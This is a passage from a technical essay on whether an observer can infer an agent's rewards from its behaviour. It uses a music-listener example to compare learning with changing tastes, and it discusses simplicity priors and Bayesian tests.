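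New environments remove experimental ambiguity. Suppose a mouse turns left at a junction, with cheese on the left and a bright lamp on the right. It may want the cheese or dislike the lamp. If a psychologist moves the cheese to the right and the mouse still turns left, its dislike of the lamp must outweigh its liking for the cheese. Each such observation adds inequalities that the reward function must satisfy, which narrows the set of candidates. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can set up any environment on a given set of situations needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is possible in theory. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a similar result for agents that value variety in their choices. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent in sufficiently different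 environments, or by watching it act on the same reward with two degrees of patience.

These results depend on a known planner. The psychologist assumed that the mouse heads for what it likes. A mouse that likes the lamp and always runs away from what it likes would behave the same way in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity, which comes from not knowing how rational the agent is. Observing the agent in more environments need not remove this ambiguity. Their theorem extends directly to any number of environments (own derivation). If the description of each situation includes its environment, the agent's behaviour across all environments is a single policy, and every reward function is still compatible with it.

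The results also require the reward to stay the same across environments. If it may have changed while the psychologist was moving the cheese, the second maze provides information only about a second reward function (own derivation).

### A whole trajectory as one policy

The theorem also covers a learner, even though its policy is fixed and a learner's behaviour changes. Armstrong and Mindermann note in a footnote that the description of the situation can include the agent's whole history, so a fixed policy can choose different actions as that history grows. Christiano's lookup table already has this form.

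Here $h$ is everything that has happened to the agent so far, and $\pi(h)$ is what it does next. Suppose the listener reads a review each day and plays jazz unless reviews in favour of folk outnumber reviews in favour of jazz. The Bayesian listener described earlier follows this rule if she starts with a belief of 0.6 in jazz and takes each review to be right 80% of the time (own derivation). The rule stays the same even though the music she plays may change from week to week. Her log records what she played after the reviews she read, while the rule also covers what she would have played after other reviews.

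This policy has at least three sensible decompositions (own derivation):

| Decomposition | Planner | Reward | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | forms an estimate $\hat R_h$ of the reward from the history and picks the action with the highest estimate | a fixed $R(a)$ | She always liked folk more and found out from the reviews. |
| Drift | picks the best action for the current reward | $R_t(a) = \hat R_{h_t}(a)$ | She liked jazz more, and then her taste changed. |
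| Fixed reward that depends on history | picks the best action | $R^\circ(h,a)$ | She has always wanted jazz after some histories and folk after others. |

The drifting reward in the table must depend on the history $h_t$ as well as the date to match the whole policy. With two evenings and one review in between, a policy specifies a choice for the first evening, a choice after a review that favours folk and a choice after one that favours jazz, so there are eight possible policies. If the listener is never indifferent and her taste changes on a fixed timetable regardless of the review, she makes the same second choice after either review, so only four of the eight policies fit. If the review itself can change her taste, all eight fit. An observer with only her log sees one review and one response, and so cannot rule out a fixed timetable.

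A drifting reward that responds to events differs little from a fixed reward that depends on history. When the listener's choices do not affect what happens later, the fixed reward $R^\circ(h,a)$ can equal the drifting reward $R_t(a)$ after history $h$. We can say that reading the review changed what she wants, or that she has always wanted jazz before such a review and folk after it, just as someone who has eaten breakfast may want the same things in life as an hour before.

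When her choices do affect later events, the two rewards have to differ. Suppose the listener values jazz at 0.6 and folk at 0.5, and one evening with folk would raise her estimate of it to 0.9. If she plays what she currently thinks best, she plays jazz on both of two evenings. A planner that maximises the total, given these estimates as a fixed reward that depends on history, starts with folk instead, because playing folk twice yields $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$ and playing jazz twice yields only 1.2. The observer can restore the match with the same correction as before, subtracting from the value of each action what the next situation is worth. On the first evening, this gives jazz a reward of $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ and folk a reward of $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$. On the last evening there is nothing to subtract. Playing jazz twice then yields 0.6 and playing folk twice yields 0.5, so the planner plays jazz, as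 she does.

In the learning decomposition, if the history contains all the listener's evidence, her estimate depends only on the history. After the same reviews she plays the same genre, whether or not she would really enjoy it more. Her planner therefore turns every reward function into the same policy, just as the planner in the indifferent pair does (own derivation). We call her a learner because we assume the reviews are evidence about her own enjoyment. That assumption is about how the reviews relate to her reward, and it is not part of the policy.

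### What the extension adds

If the description of the situation includes the history, the equivalence of learning and drift follows from Theorem 1. The theorem implies that any trajectory is compatible with both a fixed reward and a changing one, given a suitable planner for each.

The corollary adds that both planners can be sensible, so excluding absurd pairs is not enough to escape the ambiguity. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on a planner that ignores the reward, and nobody would seriously attribute that planner to a person. Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they hope that a few minimal normative assumptions and enough data will suffice to find one. An observer could assume, for instance, that people care about something, do not aim for what they hate, and have a reward that is more than a copy of their behaviour.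 These assumptions rule out all three degenerate pairs, but they allow both the listener who discovered that she likes folk and the listener who came to like it, and people often describe each other in both ways.

To choose between these two, the observer needs a further assumption about how people change. The observer might assume that tastes stay constant over a few weeks, or that a person's choices settle down as evidence accumulates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept this at the outset, writing that any guarantee about inferring a learner's preferences requires assumptions about how the learner chooses actions and learns from experience. Christiano's point about mistakes also applies, because when a person's behaviour changes, a model of their mistakes has to specify which changes corrected a mistake and which reflected a new wish.

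### Improvement and deterioration

Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. If $(p, R)$ produces a policy, then so does $(-p, -R)$, because

$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A learner that gets better at pursuing $R$ also gets worse at pursuing $-R$ (own derivation). Suppose folk is worth 1 to the listener and jazz 0. In January she plays folk on two evenings a week and by June on all seven, so her weekly regret falls from 5 to 0. If folk is instead worth $-1$ and jazz still 0, the best she could do is play only jazz, and the same change in her choices raises her weekly regret from 2 to 7. The log is the same in both cases, so an observer cannot conclude from it that she is improving without assuming something about what she wants or how she chooses.

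The flip also works for noisy choices. A Boltzmann-rational learner with constant $\beta$ and estimate $\hat R_t$ behaves exactly like an agent with constant $-\beta$ and estimate $-\hat R_t$, since the two minus signs cancel in the exponent. If the learner's estimate approaches $R$, the other agent's estimate approaches its own reward, $-R$. The other agent therefore learns its reward more and more accurately, but uses this knowledge to favor actions with low reward.

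An agent like that is as absurd as the anti-greedy pair, and any reasonable normative assumption excludes it. But the observer can also reverse the signs in only some situations (own derivation), and the result may be believable. Someone who smokes a little more each year may be getting better at giving herself what she enjoys, or worse at keeping a resolution to stop. She may pursue her other aims in the ordinary way. Readers of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discuss a similar case, in which a person drinks coffee every morning and might prefer not to. One reader points out that the same reasoning could lead an AI to infer that people want heroin and that not trying it is their mistake.

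### Longer records and experiments

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on how often an observer must go wrong when records of past behaviour have two observationally equivalent explanations. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities, but the right action is $a_0$ in one and $a_1$ in the other. A procedure that uses only the records must choose $a_0$ with the same probability in both worlds, and likewise $a_1$. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time. A longer record of the same kind does not change this bound.

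The paper adds that interventions and reliable statements of preference can distinguish such worlds. This is true if the agent would respond differently in them. In the example with two evenings, an experimenter who could try both reviews on the listener would discover whether her taste was changing on a timetable. But the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already knows the whole policy. If the policy includes histories, it covers her response to every review, question and event that an experimenter could arrange. Any two decompositions of that policy therefore predict the same outcome for every experiment on her behaviour.

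Suppose an experimenter controls everything the listener reads and can even make her forget it. Each response has an explanation on both accounts:

| Experiment | Response | Learning account | Drift account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show her a review in favour of folk | She switches to folk | She learned that she would enjoy folk more | The review gave her a taste for folk |
| Keep all reviews from her | She stays with jazz | She has no new evidence | Nothing has changed her taste |
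| Make her forget the review | She returns to jazz | She has lost the evidence | She has lost what gave her the new taste |

The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* considers experiments this extreme in discussing how an AI might learn human values. It supposes that the AI can put a person into any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do. One commenter objected that people with different experiences end up with different values, so the responses would not reflect one consistent set of preferences. The author suggested keeping the person's real memories and adding simulated experiences from the present onwards. That fixes a starting point, but it doesn't settle whether each later experience informed the person or changed them.

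Economists face the same difficulty when they try to separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose the listener is considering an open-air concert. She gives dry weather a 70% chance, and the concert is worth 1 to her if it is dry and $-1$ if it rains, so its expected value is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Another person gives dry weather a 50% chance and values the concert at 1.4 if it is dry and $-0.6$ if it rains, which also gives $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. If a gloomy forecast lowers the listener's probability of dry weather to 30%, her expected value falls to $-0.4$. The other person's expected value also falls to $-0.4$ if the forecast leaves their probability at 50% but changes their payoffs to 0.6 and $-1.4$ (own derivation).

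Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, calls it well known that ordinary choices cannot identify a person's beliefs unless the analyst assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world. He proposes adding a second uncertain event in which the person has no stake once the state of the world is settled. In the concert example, this might be a barometer reading, which does not matter to the listener if she already knows whether it will rain. Her choices that depend on the barometer then indirectly reveal her beliefs about the weather. The method still needs an assumption about her preferences, but one that is easier to accept.

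Beliefs and preferences can be hard to separate in practice even in a model with more structure. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which uses decisions by large language models as its example application, reports that predicted choices barely changed when a change in beliefs was offset by a change in utilities. The paper presents this as a feature of its estimates and does not claim that separating the two is strictly impossible.

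Experiments become informative once the observer assumes that information changes beliefs but not rewards. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, showed that an analyst can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from choice frequencies under two levels of information, if one level is strictly more informative than the other. If the analyst knows how reliable the information is, one level is enough. According to UC Irvine's announcement of Lu's 2016 talk, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, the theory assumes that the agent is Bayesian and that signals affect beliefs but not tastes.

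A version of the earlier example shows how much work the assumption does (own derivation). Suppose the listener plays jazz 73% of the time before reading a review, and 9% of the time after a review in favour of folk that both she and the observer know to be 80% reliable. The observer assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that one genre is better for her than the other by a fixed amount, and that the review changes only her belief about which one it is. Let $p$ be her initial belief in jazz, $p'$ her belief after the review, and $k$ the difference in reward multiplied by $\beta$. The logarithms of her odds of playing jazz are then

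$$k(2p - 1) \approx 1.0 \quad \text{and} \quad k(2p' - 1) \approx -2.27.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds for $p'$ are a quarter of the odds for $p$. This leaves two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is $p = 0.6$ and $k = 5$. The observer has recovered both her belief and the strength of her preference from two choice frequencies.

Her twin from the earlier example, whose rewards change and who learns nothing, plays jazz with the same two frequencies. The observer's calculation would also give the twin a belief of 0.6, although the twin never doubted which genre was better.

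The observer can test the calculation further by checking its prediction that, after a second review in favour of folk, the listener will play jazz only 1.6% of the time. If she plays it 30% of the time, at least one of the observer's assumptions is false. If the prediction is right, this is evidence against an account on which her taste could have changed by any amount, but not against one on which each review changes her taste by exactly as much as Bayes' rule would have changed her belief.

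Whether information changes a person's rewards depends on the information. It is natural to assume that a weather forecast doesn't. An evening of folk music may, because it could teach the listener to enjoy the music more as well as show her how much she already enjoys it. News such as the death of the friend she used to see a band with does change her rewards.

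## Does preferring the simpler explanation settle the matter?

People often prefer the simpler of two explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* distinguishes two uses of the rule: choosing between theories that agree on the data so far but may disagree about future data, and choosing between theories that will always make the same predictions. Later evidence can correct a bad choice only in the first case. Choosing between a learner and an agent whose drifting reward copies the learner's estimates is an example of the second.

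### The shortest program

To apply the rule, an observer needs a measure of simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an object $x$, written $K_L(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program in the computer language $L$ that outputs $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no much shorter program could reproduce it. The observer can then favour simplicity by giving each explanation a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, so that every extra bit halves the probability. The complexity of a decomposition, $K_L(p,R)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$.

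The complexity of a planner and reward function pair depends on the language used to describe it. A program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so complexities measured in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could even design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which a few basic operations have short programs. These include running a planner on a reward function to get a policy, turning a policy into a reward function that copies it, and reversing the signs of a pair. They call a language $c$-reasonable if turning any pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, adds at most $c$ bits.

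Their Proposition 7 says that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest pair that produces the policy. To prove it, take the simplest pair $(p,R)$. Running $p$ on $R$ gives the policy $\pi$, and a short addition turns $\pi$ into the greedy pair, so

$$K_L(p_g, R_\pi) \le K_L(p,R) + c.$$

The same steps work for the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs. A few more lines would turn any program that generates the listener's choices from her real wishes and habits into a program for someone who wants exactly the records she plays. Proposition 8 also shows that a pair and its negative differ in complexity by at most $c$ bits, so simplicity can favor what a person wants over its opposite only slightly.

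Both propositions are proved, but they give only an upper bound on a difference, so they don't establish whether the degenerate pairs are simpler than the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann ask only that $c$ be intuitively low, but if $c$ is 20 bits, the right pair could still be about a million times as probable as the greedy pair.

Someone might object that a short program can be very slow. The greedy planner compares all the available actions, and to find the reward for each one it has to run the whole policy. With ten genres, it runs the policy ten times to make one choice. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add a cost for running time $t$ to the program's length $l$:

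$$Kt = l + \log t \qquad \text{and} \qquad KT = l + t.$$

The indifferent pair remains among the simplest on both measures, because its planner ignores the reward and runs the policy once. The other two degenerate pairs need the extra assumption that the planner can read the reward function's source code. A planner that recognises the code as a wrapped copy of a policy can run that policy once and return the result. The appendix only sketches the proof.

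Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss a proposal that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, since in each one either the planner or the reward function is trivial. But one can use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the others, which divides the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion one likes.

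### Is the reasonable pair longer?

A preference for simplicity would clearly favour the degenerate pairs if the reasonable pair, the one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, were much longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is not close to the minimum length (Conjecture 9). They do not prove this, and they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative.

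Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that human biases are very detailed. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify the strength of this effect in every situation, including why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their second argument is that people judge rationality differently. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular pair therefore contains information about the person judging as well as the person judged. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have tried for a very long time to derive wishes from behaviour and have not found a simple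 method.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so an observer has to get the extra information from normative assumptions.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this reasoning would also defeat Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws. Degenerate explanations are also possible, in which the initial conditions are empty and the law lists everything that happens, or the initial conditions are the whole history and the law does nothing. One can build either from the correct physics with a few extra lines of code, so both are almost as simple as the simplest explanation. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

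Kokotajlo also proposed the hypothesis that the reasonable pair is itself the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, which is compatible with Proposition 7. The shortest program would then construct the person's planner and reward and run the planner on the reward. The greedy pair, which has to contain the policy, would contain all of this code and a little more. Showing that the reasonable pair is complex does not refute the hypothesis, because the policy may be just as complex. Showing that the pair contains extra information does not refute it either. From the laws of physics we can work out what would have happened under other conditions, which we cannot do from the history alone, but the laws and initial conditions may still be the shortest description of that history.

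A commenter replied that an observer who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to divide it into a planner and a reward. The division matters for counterfactual questions, such as what a person would do if they made no mistakes. The commenter expected physics to support such questions because it seems to work by simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting conditions. But they would be astonished if human behaviour really came from a reward in the head that people try to maximise. Kokotajlo had already argued that a law that just lists events predicts the same events whatever the starting conditions, so it would imply that publishing nuclear launch codes changes nothing.

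Armstrong answered that physicists do the equivalent of finding the policy, which already includes what a person would do in situations that never arise. Dividing the policy into wishes and biases is a further step with no equivalent in physics. He also argued that a program for the reasonable pair must contain enough information to generate both the policy and a complicated table of biases, so it must be longer than a program for the policy alone unless some simple method derives the biases from the policy. He accepted that such a method might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence that it doesn't. Kokotajlo thought this assumed what Armstrong needed to prove.

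Kokotajlo is right about what has been proved, and Conjecture 9 remains a conjecture. The failure to find a simple method is also weak evidence that none exists, because one could exist without anyone being able to use it (own derivation). If his hypothesis is true, a short program could extract the biases from the shortest program for the policy, which generates the reasonable pair as an intermediate step. But nobody has the shortest program for a person's behaviour, and no algorithm can find shortest programs in general.

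The comparison with physics is weaker. As another commenter noted, the same laws operate at every moment, so the history of the universe shows their effect on many different conditions. Someone observing a person sees only one policy and never sees the reward. A physicist can also set up new initial conditions and watch what follows, but an experimenter can't give someone a chosen reward function to see what their planner does with it. Two minus signs that cancel do no harm in a physical theory, but an assistant that got the signs of both the planner and the reward wrong would work against the person it was meant to help.

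### Turning one account into the other

Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the listener's choices could implement either the learning account or the drift account. A short piece of code converts each account into the other (own derivation).

Suppose the program for a learner has three parts. The first reads her history and gives each genre a number. The second picks the genre with the highest number. The third states a fixed reward function. On the learning account, the first two parts are her planner, and the numbers are her estimates of the reward in the third part. A short wrapper can delete the third part, keep the second as the planner, and label the numbers as her reward at that moment. The result is a program for the drift account that makes the same choices. If this wrapper takes $a$ bits, then

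$$K(\text{drift}) \le K(\text{learning}) + a.$$

Another wrapper takes a program for a drifting agent, labels the changing reward as an estimate, and adds a fixed reward. Any fixed reward will do, since her choices depend only on the estimate. If the observer wants her to have been right in the end, the wrapper must also name the genre she settled on, which takes one bit when there are two genres. Let $b$ be the length of this wrapper. Putting the two inequalities together gives

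$$-b \le K(\text{drift}) - K(\text{learning}) \le a.$$

The limits $a$ and $b$ do not depend on the listener's complexity or how long anyone watches her. Counting running time hardly changes these limits, because both programs calculate the same numbers and choose once. The second wrapper doesn't ensure that the estimates follow Bayes' rule, which is an additional requirement for the learner.

The language determines which program is shorter. The learning program will probably be shorter if the language has a built-in command for an agent that updates an estimate of a fixed reward, and the drift program probably will be if it has one for an agent whose taste follows a given path. A reasonable language in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense could contain either command, so their condition doesn't settle the question.

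Normally the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Two scientists who use different languages may start with different prior odds, but if the theories they are comparing make different predictions, each observation can move both scientists towards the same conclusion. The two accounts of the listener make the same predictions, so observations never change the odds set by the observer's language. If the learning program is three bits shorter in that language, the odds before the first evening are 8 to 1 in favour of learning, and they are still 8 to 1 after twenty years of evenings. For an observer whose language made the drift program three bits shorter, they would be 1 to 8 throughout.

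### A hundred evenings

We can use simplicity to choose between models that make different predictions. The minimum description length method adds the bits needed to specify a model to the bits needed to record the data using that model, and selects the model with the smaller total. A choice to which the model gave probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits to record, which is 0.15 bits at a probability of 90% and 3.32 bits at 10%.

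Suppose the listener chooses between jazz and folk on 100 evenings, and the observer considers two models (own derivation). In the first, she plays folk with probability 0.1 until some date and 0.9 afterwards. Specifying which of the 100 possible dates she switches on takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. In the second, the probability of folk rises from 0.1 towards 0.9, covering half of the remaining distance at each step (0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and so on). All steps are equally long, and the observer picks their length from ten options (10, 20 and so on up to 100 evenings), which takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

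The table gives each model's total, with its best date or step length, for two records of 100 evenings each. In the abrupt record, she plays jazz on nine of every ten evenings for the first 50 and folk on nine of every ten for the last 50. In the gradual record, she plays folk on 2 of the first 20 evenings, then on 10, 14, 16 and 17 evenings in the next four blocks of 20.

| Record | One switch | Rising curve |
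|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 6.6 + 46.9 = 53.5 bits | 3.3 + 68.4 = 71.7 bits |
| Gradual | 6.6 + 94.5 = 101.1 bits | 3.3 + 73.6 = 77.0 bits |

For the abrupt record, the switch is shorter by 18 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 300,000 to 1. The curve takes fewer bits to specify, but it predicts most of the evenings poorly. For the gradual record, the curve is shorter by 24 bits. If her exceptions are spread out, even the best switch date leaves about 25 evenings on which she plays the less likely genre. The switch's total length is then slightly more than the 100 bits needed to list her choices without a model.

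This is strong evidence about the shape of the change, but it can only help decide between learning and drift once the observer says which shape belongs to which account. The observer could match the curve with learning, because evidence accumulates, and the switch with drift, as a change of taste. The abrupt record then favours drift and the gradual record favours learning. But one concert could also have taught her how much she enjoys folk, and her taste for it could have grown slowly. With that matching, each record favours the opposite account by exactly the same number of bits. If each account may have either shape, the two accounts tie on both records, apart from the constant for relabelling.

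An observer may have good grounds for one of these pairings. For example, interviews with other listeners might have shown that their tastes usually change overnight. Comparing lengths would then be useful, but the evidence linking an abrupt change to a change of taste would come from the interviews.

### The fewest changes and the smallest changes

Researchers who allow rewards to change also use simplicity to choose one sequence of rewards from the many that fit. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the sequence with the fewest switches, assuming that the agent plans well and values variety in its choices. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period for as long as a single reward function can explain the policy throughout it, then starting a new period. They prove that this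 gives the smallest possible number of switches and that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The method was tested on simulated agents in a grid of 25 squares over 50 time steps, with each agent's reward switching five times. The algorithm found all five switches when it was given the exact policy or a policy estimated from eight million simulated runs. It found 3.5 switches on average with one million runs, and 1.1 with 200,000. When the data are less precise, an explanation with fewer switches can fit them within the margin of error. An observer who prefers the explanation with the fewest switches can therefore report that a reward was stable because there was too little data to show that it changed.

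The criterion counts changes in a learner's estimates as changes in reward (own derivation). If the listener faces the same choice every evening and her choices don't affect later evenings, the method can assign her a constant reward only while her probability of playing jazz stays constant. If she revised her estimate after each of 100 evenings, the method would count 99 reward switches, although her reward had never changed. The method looks for the simplest drift account but doesn't compare it with a learning account.

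Shehab and colleagues also propose choosing the sequence of rewards that needs the fewest features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as being at home or being near water, and that the weights may change at every step. If an agent grows a little thirstier at each moment, its reward is very simple by this criterion, since one feature is enough, but it is one of the least simple by the number of switches.

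Economists have measured the size of changes in taste instead of their number. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, asked how much of the fall in British tobacco consumption since 1980 was due to higher prices and how much to changes in taste. In their model, a consumer's utility in period $t$ is

$$v(q) + \alpha_t q^1,$$

where $q$ lists the quantities of all goods, $q^1$ is the quantity of tobacco, $v$ is a fixed utility function, and $\alpha_t$ is the shift in taste for tobacco since the first period. They look for the shifts with the smallest sum of squares, $\sum_t \alpha_t^2$, that make every observed purchase the best one the consumer could afford.

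Shifts in taste that could explain a consumer's purchases nearly always exist. Adams and colleagues prove that if the consumer buys a different quantity of tobacco in every period, changes in the taste for tobacco alone can explain any finite record of prices and purchases. This is because a shift in taste works like a change in price. Someone who comes to like tobacco less buys as though it had become more expensive, so the analyst can choose an imaginary price for each period that makes the purchases consistent. A good fit is therefore no evidence that tastes changed, and only the size of the smallest shifts needed to explain the purchases is informative. Adams and colleagues found that the effective tastes of more highly educated groups had moved further away from tobacco.

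Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, use a stricter family of models, in which utility changes once, at an unknown date, and then keeps its new form. They look for the smallest such change. They chose this family partly because some data sets do not fit it, so the model can fail.

The choice between these criteria can decide whether a change looks gradual or sudden (own derivation). Suppose a smoker's purchases over four years are consistent with any fall in her taste for tobacco, relative to the first year, of at least 1 in the second year, 2 in the third and 3 in the fourth. Minimizing the sum of squares selects falls of exactly 1, 2 and 3, a steady decline with a sum of $1 + 4 + 9 = 14$. Minimizing the number of changes selects a single fall of 3 before the second year, which fits the same purchases but has a sum of squares of 27.

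Both answers describe a change of taste because both families allow nothing else. Adams and colleagues cite growing awareness of tobacco's harm to health as a reason to expect tastes to change, and they treat a public information campaign as equivalent to a tax on smoking. But a smoker who learns that cigarettes are dangerous may have wanted to stay healthy all along. If she cuts down for that reason, she has learned about the harm smoking could do to her, but the model records this as a change of taste.

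## What does Bayesian learning rule out that changing tastes allow?

A person's taste can move in any direction and by any amount, but a Bayesian learner's beliefs have to follow Bayes' rule. An observer can't tell from the listener's log whether her beliefs followed it, because he can't see them. He can test the rule by finding out how far beliefs moved, or by following many people through the same choices.

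### The average of tomorrow's beliefs

Let $p_t$ be the listener's probability at time $t$ that jazz is the better genre for her. If she is Bayesian, then

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid \text{information at } t] = p_t.$$

A quantity with this property is called a martingale. Her belief is one because multiplying the probability of a signal by her belief after seeing it gives the probability that the signal arrives and jazz is better. Adding these up over all signals gives the probability that jazz is better, which is her present belief. For example, from a belief of 0.6 she has a 44% chance of moving to 0.27 and a 56% chance of moving to 0.86, so her expected belief is still 0.6.

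A Bayesian learner cannot expect her estimate of a reward to rise or fall on average, because she would already have adjusted it to account for the expected change. She can think a small move in one direction very likely, but only if a less likely, larger move in the other direction balances it. Someone whose tastes drift can expect a change in a particular direction. For example, she may know in March that she will be tired of jazz by June.

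### The price of a reversal

Bayes' rule also limits how often a learner can make large changes of mind (own derivation). Suppose a signal takes her from belief $p$ to belief $q$, where $p(\omega)$ and $q(\omega)$ are the probabilities she gives to a state of the world $\omega$. The probability that the signal arrives and $\omega$ is true equals $P(\text{signal})\,q(\omega)$, and it cannot exceed $p(\omega)$. This holds for every state, so

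$$P(\text{signal}) \le \min_\omega \frac{p(\omega)}{q(\omega)}.$$

When the listener's belief in jazz falls from 0.6 to 0.273, her belief in folk rises from 0.4 to 0.727, which has a probability of at most $0.4/0.727 = 0.55$. Her belief in jazz then returns from 0.273 to 0.6 with a probability of at most $0.273/0.6 = 0.455$. The round trip therefore has a probability of at most 0.25, whatever signals she receives, and ten round trips have a probability of at most $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. Her twin, whose taste drifts, can make the same ten round trips with certainty.

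The probability of a round trip is at most the ratio of the odds at its two ends. Here the odds on jazz fall from 1.5 to 0.375, so the limit is 0.25. The limit is higher for small swings, and a belief can go from 0.501 to 0.499 and back with a probability of up to 0.992. If a log shows only that she chose jazz, folk, jazz, folk, an observer can't calculate the limit without also learning how far her beliefs moved.

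### Movement and uncertainty

A related law covers every path a belief can take. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the movement of a belief as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as $p(1-p)$. They prove that for a Bayesian the two are linked:

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\right].$$

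On average, a learner's belief moves only as much as her uncertainty falls. A listener who starts with a belief of 0.6 has an uncertainty of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so her expected movement over her whole life is at most 0.24. Her first signal accounts for about 0.084 of this on average.

Ten swings between 0.6 and 0.27 add up to a movement of 2.14, about nine times the maximum expected movement of 0.24. Since movement is never negative, the probability of a total that large is at most $0.24/2.14$, or about 11%. This limit is much weaker than one in a million because it covers every path with that much movement.

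Too little movement can also count against learning, but only in a group. A single learner's belief may rise steadily in small steps because no bad news arrives. But suppose everyone in a large group goes from 0.6 to 0.01 in steps of 0.01. Each person's movement is 0.0059, while their uncertainty falls by 0.23, about 39 times as much (own derivation). Learners with correct expectations could not all do this, but people slowly losing their taste for jazz could.

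These limits rely on known bounds, which probabilities have but rewards may not. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if an observer sees only a person's changing estimates of a value with no known bounds, any path of estimates can have a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose the listener thinks there is a tiny chance that jazz is better than folk by 1,000 units, and a tiny chance that it is worse by as much (own derivation). Her estimate of the difference can then swing from 0.2 to $-0.45$ with a probability of 99.93%, if it jumps to 1,000 in the remaining 0.07% of cases. It can swing back with about the same probability, balanced by a tiny chance of falling to $-1{,}000$. Ten swings there and back then have a probability of about 98.7%. The observer can count reversals as evidence against learning only after assuming a limit on how large the difference could be.

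### Learners in a large population

Frick and colleagues need no such limit, but they need data on many people. They compare two models. In the first, which they call Bayesian evolving utility, a person's utility $u_t$ changes at random and she plans ahead with correct expectations about the changes. Her overall value for consuming $z$ now and choosing from the menu $A$ next period is

$$U_t(z, A) = u_t(z) + \delta_t\,E\left[\max_{a \in A} U_{t+1}(a) \mid \text{information at } t\right],$$

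where $\delta_t$ is the weight she puts on the future. The second model, Bayesian evolving beliefs, is the learning case already described, in which $u_t$ is her current expectation of a fixed taste.

A single round of choices cannot distinguish Bayesian learning from changing tastes. If 60% of a population play jazz this week, they may want jazz, or they may expect to like it more. Any distribution of utilities in a single period is also consistent with Bayesian learning, since people may already have learned everything they can.

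With two rounds, learners have to show what Frick and colleagues call consumption inertia. Take everyone who chose $x$ from a menu that also contained $y$, and next period offer them only $x$ and $y$. If they are learners, some of them must choose $x$ again:

$$P(x \text{ from } \{x,y\} \mid x \text{ chosen earlier}) > 0.$$

This follows from the martingale property. Someone who expects $x$ to be better by some amount must expect her later estimate of the difference to equal that amount on average. Because that average is positive, her later estimate must sometimes be positive, which means she must sometimes still prefer $x$.

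The second menu has to contain exactly two options. Suppose a listener doesn't know whether she loves jazz and hates folk or the reverse, and plays blues as a safe compromise. Once she finds out, she will never choose blues from all three genres. But she will still choose blues from just blues and jazz if she turns out to hate jazz.

Here are two invented populations of 100 listeners (own derivation):

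| Population | Jazz both weeks | Jazz, then folk | Folk, then jazz | Folk both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swappers | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Mixed | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

In both populations, 60 people play jazz in the first week and 40 in the second. The mixed population could consist of learners, but the swappers could not, because all 60 who thought jazz better would have been certain to conclude the opposite a week later. Tastes that change out of boredom could easily produce the swappers' pattern.

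Inertia is a weak requirement. The population would satisfy it if three of the 60 swappers who started with jazz and two of the 40 who started with folk had kept to their first genre. For example, all 60 might have expected jazz to be better by 0.1, and then 57 found it worse by 0.1 while three found it better by 3.9. The average is still 0.1, and the same gains and losses would explain the 40 who started with folk. The test is stricter when the scale of the rewards is known. If the better genre is worth 1 and the other 0, and all 60 start out believing with probability 0.6 that jazz is better, at most 80% of them can come to prefer folk.

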